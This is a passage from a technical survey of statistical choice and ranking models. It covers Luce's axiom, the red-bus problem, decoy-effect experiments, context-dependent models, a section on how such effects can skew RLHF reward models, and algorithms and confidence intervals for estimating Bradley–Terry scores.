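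Doignon (2023), in *On the best-worst choice model of Marley and Louviere*, gives a complete test for four options, consisting of 26 equations and 144 inequalities. Each inequality corresponds to one even and one odd ranking, and only 36 of them come from the polynomials. Colonius (2024), in *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations*, accepts this result and uses the polynomials to construct a ranking distribution for four options. The distribution reproduces the answers about one chosen pair but not necessarily those about other pairs, so the construction doesn't restore the theorem. Nobody has found a complete list of inequalities for five or more options.

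### What an unranked option means

Someone who lists A first and B second may think C and D are worse, or may never have considered them. Under Plackett–Luce with the worths above, the list has probability 4/10 × 3/6 = 20% if they considered all four options. If they considered only A and B, then C and D drop out of the denominators, and the probability is 4/7, or 57%.

Treating options that people don't know as options they rejected can reverse a result. Suppose everyone knows film X, only 20% know film Y, and 75% of those who know both prefer Y. Then 15% of people name Y as their favourite and 85% name X. An analyst who assumes that everyone considered both films will estimate X's worth at almost six times Y's, although Y's worth is three times X's among people who know both.

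The opposite mistake is to treat disliked options as unknown. Suppose everyone has seen both films but lists only those they like. Ten percent list Y above X, and the other 90% list X alone because they dislike Y. If the analyst ignores Y wherever it is missing, every remaining comparison favours Y, although 90% of people prefer X. More lists of the same kind wouldn't correct either mistake.

Survey or election rules can also cause people to leave options off their lists. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) warns that in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on public projects, the rules sometimes determine how many projects each person approves. A voter may then leave a project unapproved only because they have no approvals left.

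Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by recording which options each person saw and asking which ones they know. Varying the menu also helps, since someone who chooses Y when X is unavailable must have considered Y. But someone who chooses nothing may dislike Y or may not have noticed it. In the model of Costa and colleagues, a product ranked below buying nothing goes unsold, whether the customer dislikes it or hasn't noticed it. That is enough to predict sales if awareness stays the same, but not to predict whether advertising would help.

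## Choices that depend on the other options

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and the other half take a red bus. The bus company adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare, and nobody cares about the colour. We would expect 50% of commuters to keep driving and 25% to take each bus.

The Luce model can't produce these shares. It keeps the odds between two options the same on every menu, so the car and the red bus must remain equally popular. The two buses are equally popular too, so the model gives each option a third. Adding a bus that differs only in colour therefore cuts the predicted share of drivers from a half to a third, and with ten colours of bus the share falls to 9%. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, credit the economists Gérard Debreu and Daniel McFadden with early examples of this failure, from 1960 and 1974.

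Pair comparisons don't reveal the problem, because all three pairs are split 50–50, which fits Bradley–Terry perfectly with equal worths. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help either, because any model with equal scores and independent, identically distributed noise treats the three options alike. The independence assumption fails because someone who likes the red bus this morning also likes the blue one. A ranking distribution can easily represent this, with half the people putting the car first, a quarter ranking red≻blue≻car, and a quarter ranking blue≻red≻car.

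### Decoys

Sometimes a new option appears to help the option it resembles, rather than taking its share from that option as in the bus example. This is called the attraction effect. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which one group chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen, which served as a decoy. Only 2% chose it, but the share taking the nice pen rose to 46%.

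No random utility model can produce this result. All of them obey regularity, which means that adding the plain pen can't raise the nice pen's share above 36%. This holds no matter how the values are correlated or how much people differ, as long as the two groups come from the same population and adding an option doesn't change the values of the others. The pen choices violate both regularity and Luce's axiom, while the bus choices violate only Luce's axiom.

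As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. Huber and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had missed violations because they left out decoys, options plainly worse than another available option. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 with a rating of 70. The decoy might be a beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40, which is worse than the first beer but cheaper than the second.

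The decoys attracted only 2% of choices. If nobody chooses a decoy, any change in the other two shares breaks regularity, because one of them must rise. The option that beat the decoy outright was predicted to gain share, and it did in 18 of 24 comparisons, with an average gain of 9 percentage points over all 24. One car's share went from 44% to 66%. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers. The favoured options had 56% of the choices with decoys and 53% without.

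Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) reported 38 studies in *The Limits of Attraction*. The effect was significant in four of the five studies that described the options only with numbers, and in two of the five that added a picture or a verbal description. It was significant in none of the 27 in which people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one attribute. In one study, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one. When the chances of winning appeared as percentages, adding a slightly worse risky gamble doubled the original risky gamble's share, from 14% to 28%. When the chances appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, its share rose from 24% to 26%.

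Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that these failures are unsurprising, because other considerations can outweigh the effect and people may not notice that the decoy is worse. Other experiments have found a small effect. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017) found it in choices between gambles, but it was weaker than earlier work suggested and varied widely between people. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the favoured option 52% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no effect. Only seven differed significantly from 50%, and two of those chose it less than half the time.

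*How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* reports that British wine buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and that this tendency was weaker among frequent buyers. But such wines should sell well under any model. The data would contradict random utility only if adding a worse wine to the menu raised another wine's share.

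Despite the failed replications, random utility does not hold as a universal law, because the attraction effect is fairly dependable when people compare numbers. One of Frederick and colleagues' studies also violated regularity in the opposite direction. When they added a product called Duck Fart Spring Water to a choice between two bottled waters, the share of Volvic Spring Water fell from 70% to 52%, and the share of Penta Water rose from 30% to 46%. However, the usual attraction effect may be too rare to matter when forecasting sales of real products.

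### Nests and mixtures

The simplest fix for the bus problem is the nested logit model, which groups similar options into nests. Each nest B has a parameter λ, greater than 0 and at most 1. Let V(B) be the sum of w(j)^(1/λ) over the options in B that are on the menu. The model assumes that people first choose a nest B with probability proportional to V(B)^λ, then an option i within it with probability w(i)^(1/λ)/V(B).

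If the car and the two buses each have a worth of 1, the bus nest has weight 2^λ and the car has weight 1. At λ = 1 this is the Luce model, and the car is chosen with probability 1/3. That probability rises to 41% at λ = 0.5 and approaches 50% as λ approaches 0. Nested logit is a random utility model in which the Gumbel noise terms of two options in the same nest have correlation 1 − λ².

The analyst has to decide in advance how to group the options into nests, and Luce's axiom still holds inside each nest. If a tram joins the buses' nest, the model predicts that it will take passengers from the red and blue buses in proportion to their shares, even if it is painted red and runs along the red bus's route.

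The mixed logit model needs no nests. It divides the population into groups, each of which follows a Luce model with its own worths. If π(z) is the share of group z and w(z,i) is the worth that it gives option i, then

p(i|S) = the sum over all groups z of π(z) × w(z,i) / (the sum of w(z,k) over all k in S).

Suppose half the commuters give the car a worth of 1,000 and each bus a worth of 1, and the other half give the car 1 and each bus 1,000. The car's share is 50% with one bus and 49.9% with two.

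McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like. For a finite set of options, we can build the approximation by creating one group for each ranking in the population and giving its options worths of 1, 100, 10,000 and so on, from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Each group then picks its highest-ranked available option at least 99% of the time, so no choice probability is wrong by more than one percentage point. Replacing 100 with a larger number reduces the error further.

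This construction may need n! groups, so in practice analysts fit far fewer and get a rougher approximation. Adding groups also can't reproduce the results of the pen experiment, because each group follows a random utility model, so the population does too, and its choices obey regularity.

### Letting options shift each other's scores

To go beyond random utility, an option's score has to depend on the menu. At the extreme, every option could have a separate score on every menu, which would fit any data and predict nothing about new menus. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, proposed a compromise called the context-dependent model. Each option z on the menu shifts the score of every other option x by an amount u(x,z), and these shifts add up:

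p(x|S) = exp(the sum of u(x,z) over all other z in S) / (the sum of the same expression over all options in S).

The formula has no separate term for an option's own score because the shifts can represent it. If each option z lowers every rival's score by its own Luce score, so that u(x,z) = −u(z), the formula gives the Luce probabilities. There are n(n − 1) shifts, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities, so the model has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters.

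| Options | Luce | Context-dependent | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 4,097 |

With three options, the model can match any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, including those of the pen experiment. The odds of choosing the nice pen over the money in that experiment were 36:64 without the plain pen and 46:52 with it, a 1.57-fold increase. Adding the plain pen therefore raises the nice pen's score relative to the money's by log 1.57, or 0.45. In the Luce model, this change would have to be zero.

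For large sets of options, a smaller version of the model gives each option two short lists of r numbers, one for how other options affect it and one for how it affects them. Each shift u(x,z) is the sum of the products of matching entries in x's first list and z's second. This takes 2nr numbers for n options, so a hundred options with r = 2 need 400 numbers instead of 9,899. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) instead ties context effects to features of the options, so an analyst can see which features matter.

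We cannot identify the shifts from menus of a single size, such as pairs, however many choices we observe. Data from all menus of two different sizes are enough if at least one of the sizes is neither two nor n.

Adding up the shifts can give badly wrong shares on larger menus. To get the right shares for the car and two buses, the presence of each bus must halve the other's odds against the car. Adding a third colour then cuts each bus's odds against the car to 1:4, which makes the car's share 57% instead of 50%. With ten colours it is 98%. The Luce model errs in the opposite direction, predicting that the car's share falls towards zero as colours are added.

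Seshadri and colleagues tested the model on surveys of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travelled to work and to shopping centres. They rejected Luce's axiom (p = 10⁻⁷), and the context-dependent model predicted held-out choices better than Luce's model or mixed logit. But people in these surveys had different means of transport available, and those without a car may also have different preferences. The fitted shifts could partly reflect these differences between people rather than the menu's effect on each person's choices.

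The effect of context is clearer in their other dataset, where people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A beach is a good choice when the other two photographs show mountains, but a poor one when they show a mountain and another beach. No fixed score for the beach photograph could capture this, and the context-dependent model again outperformed both of the other models.

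### From choices to rankings

Any model of choices from menus can become a model of rankings if we use it repeatedly, as Plackett–Luce does with the Luce model. The probability of a ranking is

P(x₁≻x₂≻…≻xₙ) = p(x₁|all options) × p(x₂|all except x₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁|{xₙ₋₁, xₙ}).

The shares on each menu sum to one, so the probabilities of the n! rankings do too, without a normalising constant. Fitting is also straightforward, because a ranking of ten options counts as nine choices, from menus of ten, nine and so on down to two. A large enough set of rankings therefore includes the different menu sizes that the context-dependent model needs.

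The resulting rankings can disagree with the choices the same model predicts from smaller menus. In the pen experiment, the nice pen ranks above the money if it comes first (probability 46%) or if the plain pen comes first and the nice pen then beats the money (probability 2% × 36%). The total is 46.7%, but only 36% chose the nice pen when the money was the only alternative. Under Plackett–Luce, the two figures would always be equal.

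In *Learning Rich Rankings*, Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2020) compared this ranking model with Plackett–Luce and Mallows. They fitted each model to four fifths of the data and averaged −log P over the remaining rankings, so lower figures are better. The figures for the context-dependent model are for lists of eight numbers.

| Data | Plackett–Luce | Context-dependent | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
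| Ten kinds of sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 22.23 |
| Election, Dublin North | 8.36 | 7.59 | 11.65 |
| Election, Dublin West | 6.36 | 5.86 | 7.21 |
| Election, Meath | 8.46 | 7.56 | 11.85 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 | 238.5 |
| Search results | 12.2 | 9.8 | 22.5 |

The gap of 0.77 for sushi means that the context-dependent model gave a typical held-out ranking about 2.2 times the probability that Plackett–Luce gave it. With ten kinds of sushi, lists of eight numbers make the context-dependent model as flexible as its full version, so it has 89 free parameters, compared with nine for Plackett–Luce. The extra parameters made little difference on another collection of datasets, where the two models scored 5.54 and 5.52.

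The Mallows figures are weak evidence about the Mallows model. At φ = 1 the model makes all rankings equally likely, which for ten kinds of sushi would score log(10!), or 15.1. A properly fitted Mallows model should therefore score about 15.1 or lower, but the reported score is 22.2. Seshadri and colleagues used a quick approximate method to find the central ranking, and they acknowledge that the fitted model did worse than treating all rankings as equally likely.

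In the elections, the context-dependent model was about as good as Plackett–Luce at predicting first choices and much better at predicting the next few. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters list one party's candidates and then stop. If so, we can infer which party a voter supports from the candidates they have already ranked. Voters with fixed rankings who support different parties would produce the same pattern, just as the bus passengers did. The gains over Plackett–Luce are therefore not evidence that menus change anyone's preferences. The comparison also didn't include a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, which might have captured the party differences too.

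### Rewarding the wrong response

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the bus problem can make a reward model favour the response that most annotators like less. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of response, 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between responses of the same kind. If a menu contains two responses of the first kind and one of the second, the majority split evenly between the first two, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

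A reward model that assumes Luce's axiom gives the minority's response the highest score, by a margin of log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. A language model trained to maximise that score learns to give the response that 60% of people like less. If the menu had contained one response of each kind, the majority's response would have won 60% of the time and scored 0.41 higher than the minority's.

Xu and colleagues proved a more general version for menus of k responses, where k is at least three. The original language model writes the responses independently, and a fraction ζ of them are of the majority's kind. The reward model gives all responses of the same kind the same score. With unlimited data, training then produces only the minority's kind of response whenever the majority's share of annotators is below

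F = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

F is the average fraction of responses of the majority's kind on menus that contain both kinds. If ζ is 80%, F is 60% for menus of three and 66% for menus of four, so a majority of 60% loses when menus have four responses. A mixed pair has one response of each kind, so F is always 50% for pairs and the majority wins. The majority is more likely to lose if the language model already writes mostly what the majority wants.

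The theorem assumes that annotators fall into exactly two camps and see no difference between responses of the same kind. It also assumes that the usual penalty for departing from the original language model becomes negligible as the amount of data grows. With a penalty of fixed strength, training would still push the model in the wrong direction, but not all the way.

To see whether the problem arises with real text, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was told to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. When each training menu had three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, accuracy fell below 50%. The experiment confirms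 the mechanism, but it used only one question, simulated annotators, and menus that always had the same three-to-one imbalance.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice from a larger menu into several pair comparisons, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The conversion doesn't help in their three-response example. If we record the chosen response as beating each of the other two, the minority's response beats each rival by 40 to 30, and Bradley–Terry gives it the same lead of 0.29. If annotators instead rank all three responses, the majority place both of their favourites above the minority's, and fitting Plackett–Luce gives the minority's response half the worth of each of the others.

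Standard reward models largely avoid the problem because they learn from pairs, but some other training methods don't. Inclusive learning, for example, treats the probability that the language model generates a response as that response's worth. Suppose there are 10 possible responses of the kind the majority prefers and 100 of the kind the minority prefers. If majority responses win 60% of pair comparisons against minority ones, each minority response becomes two thirds as probable as each majority response. Because there are ten times as many minority responses, the trained model gives a majority response only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

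## Estimating scores from comparisons and rankings

Suppose people compare each pair of three options, A, B and C, ten times. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 6–4, and A beats C 8–2. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over C should be the product of the other two odds, 7/3 × 6/4 = 3.5, but the observed odds are 4. No scores reproduce all three results exactly, so we need a rule for choosing the best-fitting scores, usually maximum likelihood.

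### Matching wins

Write c(i,j) for the number of times i beat j, and n(i,j) for the number of times the two met. If the comparisons are independent, the log-likelihood of the scores is

ℓ(u) = the sum of c(i,j) log p(i,j) over all ordered pairs, where p(i,j) is the logistic function of u(i) − u(j).

The second derivative of each term with respect to the difference u(i) − u(j) is −c(i,j) p(i,j) p(j,i), which is never positive. The log-likelihood is therefore concave: it has no separate local peaks, and any point where its slope is zero is a maximum. Its slope with respect to u(i) is the sum of c(i,j) − n(i,j) p(i,j) over all opponents j. Setting this to zero gives

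observed wins of i = the sum of n(i,j) p(i,j) over all opponents j.

The right-hand side is i's expected number of wins under the model. In the example, the fitted scores must give A 15 expected wins, B 9 and C 6.

Elo chess ratings are updated using the same slope, which after one game is 1 − p(i,j) if i won and −p(i,j) if i lost. Elo adds a multiple of this number to i's rating, so an unexpected win raises the rating more than an expected one. Fang and colleagues describe this as climbing the Bradley–Terry likelihood one game at a time.

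### Hunter's algorithm

The win-matching equations generally have no closed-form solution. Zermelo solved them by starting from any positive worths and repeatedly replacing each w(i) with

(total wins of i) / (the sum of n(i,j)/(w(i) + w(j)) over all opponents j).

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, treated this as a case of the general minorise–maximise method. The log-likelihood is awkward to maximise because each term −log(w(i) + w(j)) depends on two worths. The method replaces this curve with the straight line that touches it at the current worths and lies below it everywhere else. The new function has a separate term for each option, so it is easy to maximise, and doing so gives Zermelo's update. Because the new function never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current worths, any step that raises the new function also raises the log-likelihood.

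If all worths start at 1, every denominator in the example is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, so the first step gives worths of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The table continues from there, with the worths rescaled to sum to 3.

| Step | A | B | C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 62.5% | 60.0% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 66.9% | 61.3% | 76.2% |
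| 3 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 69.0% | 61.1% | 77.8% |
| Limit | 1.79 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 70.9% | 60.9% | 79.1% |
| Observed | | | | 70% | 60% | 80% |

The error roughly halves with each step, and after eight steps every win rate is within 0.1 percentage points of its limit. Each fitted rate differs from the observed rate by 0.9 points, but the differences cancel in every option's total. For example, A's expected wins are 7.09 over B and 7.91 over C, which add up to 15.

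Hunter extended the method to Plackett–Luce, where the numerator becomes the number of times an option was chosen while others remained. The denominator is a sum over every choice in which the option was available, and each term is one divided by the total worth of the options available at that choice. The method took 26 steps on a season of 36 NASCAR races with 83 drivers. A modified Newton–Raphson method, which also uses second derivatives, took fewer steps but needed about 65 times as much arithmetic.

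The algorithm can also be very slow. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) relates its speed to how well the comparisons connect the options. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the win-matching equations to get a different update:

new w(i) = (the sum of c(i,j) w(j)/(w(i) + w(j))) / (the sum of c(j,i)/(w(i) + w(j))).

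This update has the same solution as Zermelo's. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it needed 12 steps on average, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's. On five real datasets, it needed between 3 and 41 times fewer steps. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) reports speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times for a similar update that handles comparisons of more than two options.

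Newman's method updates the worths one at a time, since updating them simultaneously can fail to converge. Suppose two options have a 7–3 record and both worths start at 1. Updating both at once gives 7/3 and 3/7, then 1 and 1 again, and the worths alternate between these pairs forever. Updating one and then the other gives the correct ratio of 7:3 immediately.

### Unbeaten options

If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, its expected wins could match its observed wins only if its chance of beating each rival were exactly 100%, which no finite score achieves. Raising A's score would always raise the likelihood, so a computer program searching for the maximum would stop at some arbitrary large number.

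In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a finite solution. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other at least once. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from each winner to each option it beat, there must be a path along the arrows from any option to any other. When this condition holds, the scores are finite and unique, except that we can add the same constant to all of them.

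The condition can fail in two ways. If the groups never met, the data provide no way to compare their scores. If they met and one group won every time, the estimated gap between their scores grows without limit. Real data often fail the condition. Hunter had to remove four NASCAR drivers who finished last in every race they entered. Removing an unbeaten option is a poor remedy, since it may well be the best.

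The alternative is a prior, a probability distribution for the scores before we see any data. Newman uses one that is equivalent to giving every option one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent with a worth of 1. Every option has then both beaten and lost to the same opponent, so Ford's condition always holds. With this prior, if A beats B in their only comparison, the fitted chance that A beats B is 74%, and if A wins 10–0 it is 94%. A Gaussian prior amounts to subtracting a multiple of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. Both kinds of prior pull the scores together, but their influence fades as real comparisons accumulate.

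Priors also help when the scores are finite but based on little data. In Hunter's fit, P. J. Jones, who finished fourth in his only race, scored 4.15, while Mark Martin, who averaged twelfth place over 36 races, scored 2.08.

Maximising the likelihood times the prior gives a single set of scores, whereas a full Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution over scores. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) simplifies the Bayesian calculation by adding unobserved variables. As in the derivation of Plackett–Luce, each comparison can be treated as a race between two exponential waiting times. We see which option wins but not the winning time. The algorithm draws the winning times given the current worths, then draws new worths given those times, and repeats. With a suitable prior, both steps only require draws from gamma distributions.

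If the options have known features, the prior can link their scores. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) treats the score as an unknown function of the features and uses a prior under which similar options tend to have similar scores. Someone's choices among some dishes can then predict, with a measure of uncertainty, their choices among dishes they have never compared. Reward models also learn a function rather than a separate score for each option.

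### Random walks from losers to winners

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) estimates worths from a random walk over the options. Let d be the largest number of opponents any option has. From option i, the walk moves to each opponent j with probability equal to j's share of wins against i, divided by d. Otherwise it stays at i. An option's estimated worth is the long-run share of time the walk spends there.

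In the example, d is 2. From A, the walk therefore moves to B with probability 0.3/2 = 0.15, moves to C with probability 0.2/2 = 0.10, and stays with probability 0.75. In the long run it spends 59.6% of its time at A, 24.8% at B and 15.6% at C. The maximum likelihood worths, as shares of their total, are 59.7%, 24.5% and 15.8%.

To see why this works, suppose the observed shares equal the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. If the walk is at each option in proportion to its worth, the flow from i to j is proportional to

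w(i) × w(j)/(w(i) + w(j)),

which is also the flow from j to i. The flows cancel, so these proportions persist. With real data the shares contain sampling error, and the estimate differs slightly from maximum likelihood. Unlike maximum likelihood, it also takes account of which opponents an option beat.

Negahban and colleagues found in simulations that the walk was as accurate as maximum likelihood. Scoring each option by its share of wins was much less accurate when options faced different opponents. Comparing each pair more times did not remove the error, because the share of wins ignores how strong the opponents were.

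Rank Centrality gives a pair compared once the same weight as a pair compared a thousand times. Maystre (2018), in *Efficient Learning from Comparisons*, developed a version called Luce Spectral Ranking that uses counts instead of shares and also handles menus of more than two options. Each choice from a menu of k options adds 1/k to the rate at which the walk moves from each rejected option to the chosen one. When every pair has been compared equally often, as in the example, the two methods give the same result.

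The iterated version reaches the maximum likelihood answer exactly. It replaces 1/k with one divided by the total worth of the menu, using the worths from the previous round, and then finds the new long-run shares. When the worths stop changing, the flows into and out of each option balance:

the sum of w(j) c(i,j)/(w(i) + w(j)) = the sum of w(i) c(j,i)/(w(i) + w(j)), over all opponents j.

Moving everything to one side turns this into the win-matching condition. In the example, the shares after the second round are within 0.01 percentage points of the maximum likelihood shares. For 1.13 million comparisons of 16,187 YouTube videos, Maystre's iterated method took 12 rounds and seven minutes, while Hunter's algorithm took 8,680 steps and more than six hours.

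### Splitting rankings into pairs

Analysts often split rankings into pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them, a practice known as rank breaking. If the rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model, using all the pairs gives estimates that converge to the right scores as the amount of data grows, because the two models give the same probabilities for pairwise comparisons.

Using only some pairs from each ranking can bias the estimate. In the earlier Plackett–Luce example with worths of 3, 2 and 1, this happens if we keep only the pairs of options next to each other in the ranking, or only the pair ranked first and last.

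| Pairs used | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 67% | 75% |
| Neighbours only | 58% | 64% | 69% |
| First and last only | 67% | 71% | 83% |

Neighbours in a ranking tend to be options whose totals were close on that occasion, so keeping only the comparisons between neighbours makes the options look more alike than they are. Keeping only the comparisons between the highest and lowest ranked options makes them look more different. More rankings would not correct either error.

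Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, worked out which selections of pairs are safe. Under Plackett–Luce, if we compare an option with any option ranked below it, we must compare it with all of them and weight these pairs equally. The weight may differ between positions. So it is safe to compare only the winner with all the other options, since the odds between two potential winners don't depend on the other options. For models with symmetric noise, such as Thurstone's, Zhao and Xia recommend using all pairs with equal weight.

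Even a safe selection of pairs wastes information, because the pairs from one ranking are not independent. A driver who beats 42 others in one race gets 42 pairwise wins from a single performance. With ten equally good options, fitting all 45 pairs takes about 15% more rankings than fitting Plackett–Luce directly to reach the same precision. For very long lists, the extra share of rankings needed approaches a third. The usual formula for the standard error is also wrong, because it treats the pairs as independent. For the same ten options, the true standard error is 1.9 times what the formula gives.

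These figures are for a method that maximises the pairwise likelihood. Faster approximations can lose more accuracy. Maystre compared Luce Spectral Ranking on whole rankings with the same kind of random walk on rankings split into pairs, measuring each result's distance from the full maximum likelihood scores. Splitting made the distance almost four times as large for both the NASCAR races and a survey of 100 kinds of sushi. Fitting whole rankings also takes little computation, so there is now little reason to split them for a single Plackett–Luce model. Splitting can still be useful for mixture models, which are harder to fit.

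### How quickly the error falls

We can estimate how precise the scores are from the curvature of the log-likelihood near its maximum. A convenient way to do this is to treat the options as points in an electrical network, with a wire of conductance n(i,j) p(i,j) p(j,i) between each pair i and j. The variance of the estimated difference u(i) − u(j) is then approximately the resistance between i and j in the whole network.

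In the example, the direct wire between A and B has a conductance of 2.06, and the route through C adds 0.98. The variance is 1/3.04, so the standard error is 0.57. Without the comparisons involving C, the standard error would be 0.70.

| Difference | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| B − C | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| A − C | 1.33 | 0.60 |

Comparing each pair four times as often would quadruple every conductance and halve every standard error. In general, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per pair.

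The error also depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose 100 options are about equally good and we compare each one ten times with the next in a chain, making 990 comparisons. The estimated difference between neighbours has a variance of 0.4, and these variances add along the chain, so the estimated difference between the two ends has a standard error of 6.3. If we instead spread the 990 comparisons over randomly chosen pairs, the standard error for a typical pair is about 0.7. Negahban and colleagues measure how well the comparisons connect the options by the spectral gap, which is large when the position of a random walk between compared options soon becomes almost independent of where it started. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the gap.

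Real schedules can be far from random. Tennis players mostly meet their contemporaries, so comparing players from different eras relies on long chains of matches. Fang and colleagues calculated a gap of 0.05 for a network of 1,103 tennis players, against 0.67 for a random network of similar size.

We can't estimate the difference between two options' scores unless a path of comparisons connects them. Suppose we compare each pair of n options with probability p. The expected number of options with no comparisons is then about n e^(−np). This falls to 1 when p is log(n)/n, which is also the threshold at which the whole network becomes connected. For 1,000 options the threshold is about 0.7%, or 3,450 of the 499,500 pairs. With half that many pairs, about 32 options would have no comparisons, and with twice as many, there would almost certainly be none.

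The number of scores to estimate grows with the number of options, so the standard theory of maximum likelihood doesn't automatically apply to such sparse data. Fang and colleagues describe a 2020 proof that the estimated scores converge uniformly to the true ones, which required p to be of order (log n)³/n, and later work that reduced this to the threshold order of log(n)/n. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) showed that Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood with a penalty can both identify the K best options with the least data possible, up to a constant factor.

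### Intervals for scores and ranks

To construct confidence intervals, we need the distribution of the errors as well as a proof of convergence. Fang and colleagues describe the breakthrough as a 2023 proof by Gao and colleagues that the errors of both maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality are approximately Gaussian on random networks only slightly denser than the threshold. Papers from 2025 extended such results to comparisons of several options and to fixed networks in which some options have many more comparisons than others, within limits. One showed that a two-step random-walk method with suitable weights is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples.

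Intervals for ranks are harder because a rank depends on many score differences. One approach is to compute intervals for all the score differences so that the intervals are likely to all be correct together. An option's best possible rank is then one plus the number of options that score higher according to these intervals, and its worst possible rank is the total number of options minus the number that score lower.

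In the example, a 95% interval for A − C alone is 1.33 ± 1.18, which excludes zero. For all three intervals to contain the true differences together 95% of the time, we multiply the standard errors by about 2.34 instead of 1.96. The interval for A − C becomes 1.33 ± 1.41, which includes zero. So after 30 comparisons, any of the three options could still hold any rank. With 40 comparisons per pair and the same win rates, A would be first by this standard, but B and C could still be in either order.

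With many options, the right multiplier is difficult to calculate exactly. Fang and colleagues describe the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap as an effective way to estimate it. The computer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the error by a random Gaussian number, records the largest error among the differences, and repeats this many times. A newer method, repro samples (2025), doesn't need the errors to be Gaussian. All these intervals allow for sampling error but not for a wrong model.

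### Choosing the next comparison

So far the schedule has been fixed in advance. If we can choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers, we can stop comparing pairs whose order is already clear. Busa-Fekete and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by how far its win rate is from one half. A standard 95% interval for the win rate, based on Hoeffding's inequality, becomes narrower than that gap on each side after

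- 21 comparisons if the true rate is 80%
- 185 if it is 60%
- 4,612 if it is 52%.

Comparing every pair 185 times would therefore waste most of the comparisons on easy pairs and still leave the hardest pairs undecided. An adaptive method can also use fewer comparisons by accepting an option that is nearly the best, because telling nearly equal options apart takes thousands of comparisons.

The best pair to compare depends on the goal. To find the best option, we can drop any that have clearly lost and concentrate on the leaders. To estimate all the scores, we want close contests throughout the list, because one comparison adds p(1 − p) to the conductance between two options, where p is the probability that the first beats the second. This amount is 0.25 for an even contest but only 0.09 when one option wins 90% of the time.

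Sorting algorithms need few comparisons to find closely matched options. Quicksort picks an option, compares all the others with it, and then sorts the winners and losers separately in the same way. It needs about 11,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 options, 2% of all pairs, and most of the later comparisons are between options of similar worth. Maystre proved that Quicksort still gives a good ranking when some answers are wrong, under certain assumptions about how the scores are spread. Maystre's practical method runs a sorting algorithm repeatedly until it reaches the limit on comparisons. It used data about as efficiently as more elaborate adaptive methods, with a small fraction of the computation.

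Choosing each pair adaptively doesn't change the Bradley–Terry likelihood, as long as the choice depends only on earlier answers. But if we stop comparing a pair as soon as one option seems clearly ahead, the observed win rate is biased, because we tend to stop after a lucky run. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every answer also creates many chances for a false result, so adaptive methods need wider intervals that remain valid at every check.

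## Populations that disagree: what comparisons reveal

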